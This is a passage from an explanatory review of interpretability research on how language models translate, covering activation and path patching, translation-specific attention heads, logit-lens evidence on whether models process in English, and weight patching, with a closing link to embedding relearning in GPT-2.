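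Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found something similar in a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They compared prompts that asked for translations into closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian. In layers 24 and 25, 50 directions from a large learned list captured 91% to 95% of the average difference between the hidden states, so the requested language was easy to identify from them. But when they replaced the hidden state at the end of one prompt with one from the other, the output language changed in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without the replacement. The model may have taken the language from other positions in the prompt, which they did not change.

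### Activation patching on one prompt

Take the prompt *English: "cloud" - Français: "*, which the model should continue with *nuage*. With made-up probabilities, activation patching works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes this prompt and gives *nuage* a probability of 0.80. The experimenter saves all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the prompt contains "ant" in place of "cloud". The model now favours *fourmi* ("ant"), and *nuage* drops to 0.01.
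3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state with the saved one from the clean run. This might be the hidden state at the last position after layer 20. The remaining layers continue from there.
4. The experimenter compares the probabilities. If *nuage* rises to 0.60, the replacement has recovered (0.60 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 75%, of the difference.

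The two prompts differ only in the English word, so the saved hidden state must have contained information about "cloud" that the later layers can use. Repeating the procedure for every layer and position shows which positions hold this information at each layer. If a translation has several tokens, researchers usually measure the probability of the first token.

The result depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and which run receives the replacement. If the corrupted prompt kept "cloud" but asked for Italian, the same procedure would find the hidden states that carry information about the target language. The experimenter can also put a hidden state from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure how much less likely *nuage* becomes. If two components can each supply the word, replacing only one this way has little effect, although either could restore the answer in the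 corrupted run.

Patching a component affects everything that depends on it, so it doesn't show which later components pass the effect on. Path patching tests one chosen route from a sender component to a receiver. The experimenter replaces the sender's output and holds other components at their original values, so the change can reach the receiver only along that route. Suppose replacing the output of a layer-14 component lowers the score of *nuage* by 3 points, but by only 0.5 when a layer-20 component keeps its original output. Most of the effect then goes through the layer-20 component.

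### The components behind word translation

*Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used path patching on single words, mainly in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It checked the results on the 13-billion version and on Mistral 7B. Attention in these models is divided among many heads, which work in parallel and each draw information from other positions in their own way. The smaller Llama 2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

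They used between 115 and 139 words for each of Chinese, German, Russian and French, and kept only those that the model translated correctly. For each normal prompt, such as one asking for "cloud" in Chinese, they wrote a corrupted version in which "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language. They put one component's output from the corrupted run into the normal run, held the other attention heads fixed, and measured the relative change in the score of the right word:

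δ = (patched score − original score) / original score.

They called a head crucial if this change was larger than 1%. Fewer than 5% of the heads were crucial, most of them in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads, and the two directions of a pair, such as English to Chinese and Chinese to English, shared more than 70%.

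Feedforward networks before layer 15 had almost no effect on the score. Many later ones changed it by more than 5%, and the last one changed it by 70%. The 70% figure is less informative because the last network sits directly before the output layer, where any disturbance is likely to affect the score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the heads by replacing their outputs with averages from the corrupted prompts. English-to-Chinese translation accuracy fell sharply as they disabled more of the crucial heads, but stayed within about 2% when they disabled random ones. Some of the crucial heads drew mainly on the word to be translated, some on the language names and punctuation, and some on neighbouring tokens.

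These heads matter for translation, but the corrupted prompts limit what the test can find. Because "cloud" appears in both versions of the prompt, a component that responds only to that word gives the same output in both runs, and swapping its output changes nothing. The test is therefore good at finding components that carry the request for Chinese, but it could easily miss those that contain the meaning of "cloud".

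Zhang and colleagues also trained only the crucial heads on translated sentences, and report that 64 heads were enough. From English to German, the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 13.0 to 27.6 BLEU, almost the same as after training the whole model (27.9). The model's score on a test of general knowledge held steady, whereas training the whole model lowered it by almost 6 points. This is a useful way to improve a model, but it is weak evidence about where the model had stored its translation knowledge, because training the same number of randomly chosen components raised the score to 22.7, two thirds of the gain.

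### Separate heads for language and meaning

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) extended this work to whole sentences and used two kinds of corrupted prompt. They tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions. Their clean prompt contained five sentences with their translations, then a sixth for the model to translate. It didn't name the languages or say that the task was translation, so the model had to infer both from the examples.

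To find heads that carry the target language, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. To find heads that carry the meaning, they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then put each head's average output from clean prompts into the corrupted run and measured

Δ = log p(correct token, patched) − log p(correct token, corrupted).

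A sentence has many tokens, so a position for the measurement had to be chosen. The model's predictions after the clean and corrupted prompts were compared at every position in the correct translation, and the measurement was taken where the predictions differed most. Measuring at the first token instead gave much the same top heads.

In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only 5 to 10 heads stood out in each test, about 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions. The heads for language and for meaning were mostly different. When Lasnier and colleagues took the top 5% of heads from each test, the two lists shared about 23% of their entries (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with the 5% expected by chance.

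They next gave the model a sentence without examples or instructions, and added the average outputs of about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the meaning heads. The model then translated about as well as it did with instructions in the prompt. Adding the outputs of only one kind of head led to poor translations.

Lasnier and colleagues told the model which language to translate into, then set the outputs of some heads to zero. The effects depended on whether the model was translating from or into English. When it translated from English, removing just 1% of the language heads made it stray from the target language and mix several languages in one sentence. Removing meaning heads did more gradual damage, and the model often repeated the original sentence. When it translated into English, it kept writing English whichever heads were removed, but removing the meaning heads made its translations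 much worse. Lasnier and colleagues think that English is the model's default and that it needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages.

These experiments don't show where the model stores the translations of particular words. The inserted outputs were averages over many sentences, so they can't have contained the fact that *cane* means "dog". The averages for meaning also worked about as well when taken from a different language pair, except for Wolof, which the model handles badly. These heads seem to carry something like an instruction to preserve the meaning, and the model must get the words from somewhere else.

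Which heads researchers identify also depends on the test they use. When Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2, four of the top five heads from Zhang and colleagues' English–Chinese list were language heads. This fits how Zhang and colleagues corrupted their prompts, which was to remove the name of the language. But the head at the top of their list had almost no effect in Lasnier and colleagues' test.

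### English or concepts shared between languages

A model translating from French to Chinese might first turn the French word into English, or into a concept that belongs to no particular language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of English with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers. They tested Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, with prompts that called for a Chinese word.

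In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word overtook it only towards the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70.

Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained mostly on English. They did not conclude that the model translates everything into English. To illustrate how concepts could lie closer to English, suppose the first number in each vector stands for the concept of a flower and the second for the language. The output vector for "flower" is (1, 0.5) and the one for the Chinese 花 is (0.7, −0.5).

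A hidden state of (5, 0) contains the concept but no language. Its scores are 5 for "flower" and 3.5 for 花, so the logit lens gives "flower" 4.5 times the probability of 花. If later layers change the hidden state to (5, −3), the scores become 3.5 and 5, and the ratio reverses. The logit lens therefore shows English first and Chinese second, although the hidden state never contained anything specific to English.

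Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether the model uses such concepts. They gave Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters one prompt asking for "book" from German to Italian and another asking for "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then put the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

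- Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave *limone*, the Italian for "lemon".
- In later layers, it gave *libro*, the Italian for "book".

In the middle range, the replacement changed the language but not yet the concept. The end of the prompt therefore carries the target language before it carries the word's meaning. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study that found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

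These results could still mean that the model represents "book" separately for each language and translates between each pair of languages in a separate way. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then used the average to replace the hidden states for the French word for "lemon". If each language had its own representation, averaging them should have made the translation worse. Instead, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the hidden states came from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not produce this increase. The main result also held for other models, including Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Aya 23.

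This is good evidence that the model uses a representation shared by several languages, at least for simple words such as "book" and "lemon", but it doesn't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If the model turned all five words into something like the English "book", their average would also be something like "book", and the experiment would still succeed.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English has a special role. Using the logit lens, they found that when models processed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, words that carry a lot of meaning first appeared in a form close to English. They also tried to steer the models by adding vectors to their hidden states, and vectors computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the prompt's language. The steering result is stronger evidence than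 the logit lens alone because it involves an intervention, but a model trained mostly on English might simply produce cleaner vectors from English text.

The method used to read hidden states can also affect how much a model appears to rely on English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states. The logit lens often pointed to English. A method that compares each hidden state with typical hidden states for each language pointed more often to the language of the prompt. The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, did too. But the tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final output, so it could hide an intermediate English stage. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason.

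The models also differed, with English prominent in Llama 2 and much less so in Apertus, a more multilingual model. Bayazit and colleagues didn't change any hidden states, so they can't say which method best describes what the models do. But their results make it hard to conclude from the logit lens alone that a model works in English.

Qian and Scherrer added evidence from patching experiments in November 2026. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other, then took the hidden state from the end of the successful prompt and inserted it into the failing one. As controls, they inserted hidden states from unrelated sentences and hidden states averaged over many sentences.

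When the successful prompt asked for English, inserting its hidden state at layer 16 of Gemma 3 usually switched the output to English. Hidden states from unrelated sentences worked just as well, so the switch did not depend on the sentence's content. At layer 17, it began to matter whether the sentence matched. On multiple-choice questions about a text, accuracy after inserting the hidden state from a successful run in another language was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With hidden states from unrelated questions, accuracy never rose much above the 25% expected from guessing.

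The table shows the layers at which these effects began in the three models.

| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models start with English as a default, then make the content available, and select the requested language last. The order is convincing, but "default" slightly overstates the result. The inserted hidden states came from prompts with English as the target language, so the experiment shows that a request for English takes effect early, but not that the model uses English when the target language is Khmer. The early signal also can't be an English translation of the sentence, because it worked equally well when taken from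 a different sentence.

The patching results therefore suggest that models use representations shared by several languages, probably with some bias towards English in models trained mainly on English. They don't support the idea that the model translates everything into English words first and then into the output language.

### Where the parameters store the knowledge

A component can be essential to translation without storing translation knowledge. Suppose a feedforward network in layer 5 turns "cloud" into a concept, and an attention head in layer 16 copies that concept to the end of the prompt. Patching the head's output would restore the French translation, *nuage*, so the head would look important. But its parameters contain only a rule for copying, which would work equally well for other concepts, such as "ant".

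Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, propose a way to separate the two. They take two models with the same design, a base model and a version with further training that has some additional ability. They give both models the same input, copy the parameters of one component from the trained model into the base model, and measure how much of the ability appears:

E = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base),

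where *F* measures how strongly the ability shows up inside the model. In the example above, copying the head's parameters would achieve little if both models copy information in the same way. Copying the feedforward network's parameters would help if the further training had taught that network about clouds.

Sun and colleagues tried this on instruction following, such as writing only in capital letters or without commas. They mainly used pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. On the capital-letters task, ordinary activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to individual units of the feedforward networks in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered only a little of the ability. Restoring the early units recovered much more. The heads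 apparently collected and passed on information that other components had produced.

Testing every feedforward unit in the largest model with this method took the equivalent of about 20 days on three graphics processors. An approximation took 28 seconds but found only about half of the top units that the full test identified.

Sun and colleagues didn't test translation, although suitable pairs of models exist. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on another billion tokens of web text changed which heads were crucial, whereas training it on translated sentences hardly changed them. They patched only activations, so it is unclear where the new knowledge is stored. Weight patching could help find it, but would miss translations the base model already knew, because it can detect only differences between the two models.

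### What patching can say about an English-only model

All the translation studies in this section prompted multilingual models to translate. Even Llama 2 was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, roughly ten thousand times the amount of Dutch that GPT-2 was probably trained on. The components found in such models are therefore weak evidence about what GPT-2 contained before de Vries and Nissim gave it a Dutch vocabulary.

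Patching could still be useful for embedding relearning. The English and Italian versions of GPT-2 have the same frozen body, so an experimenter could take the hidden state for *cane* from an Italian sentence and put it into an English one. Patching between separately trained models required a fitted map, but these two versions should not need one. If the English version then continued as though the sentence were about a dog, this would show that the body can use the two words in the same way, which a dictionary test can't show. It would not show why, since stored translations and shared structure would both produce this result. Weight patching couldn't distinguish these explanations either, because the two versions differ only in their embeddings.
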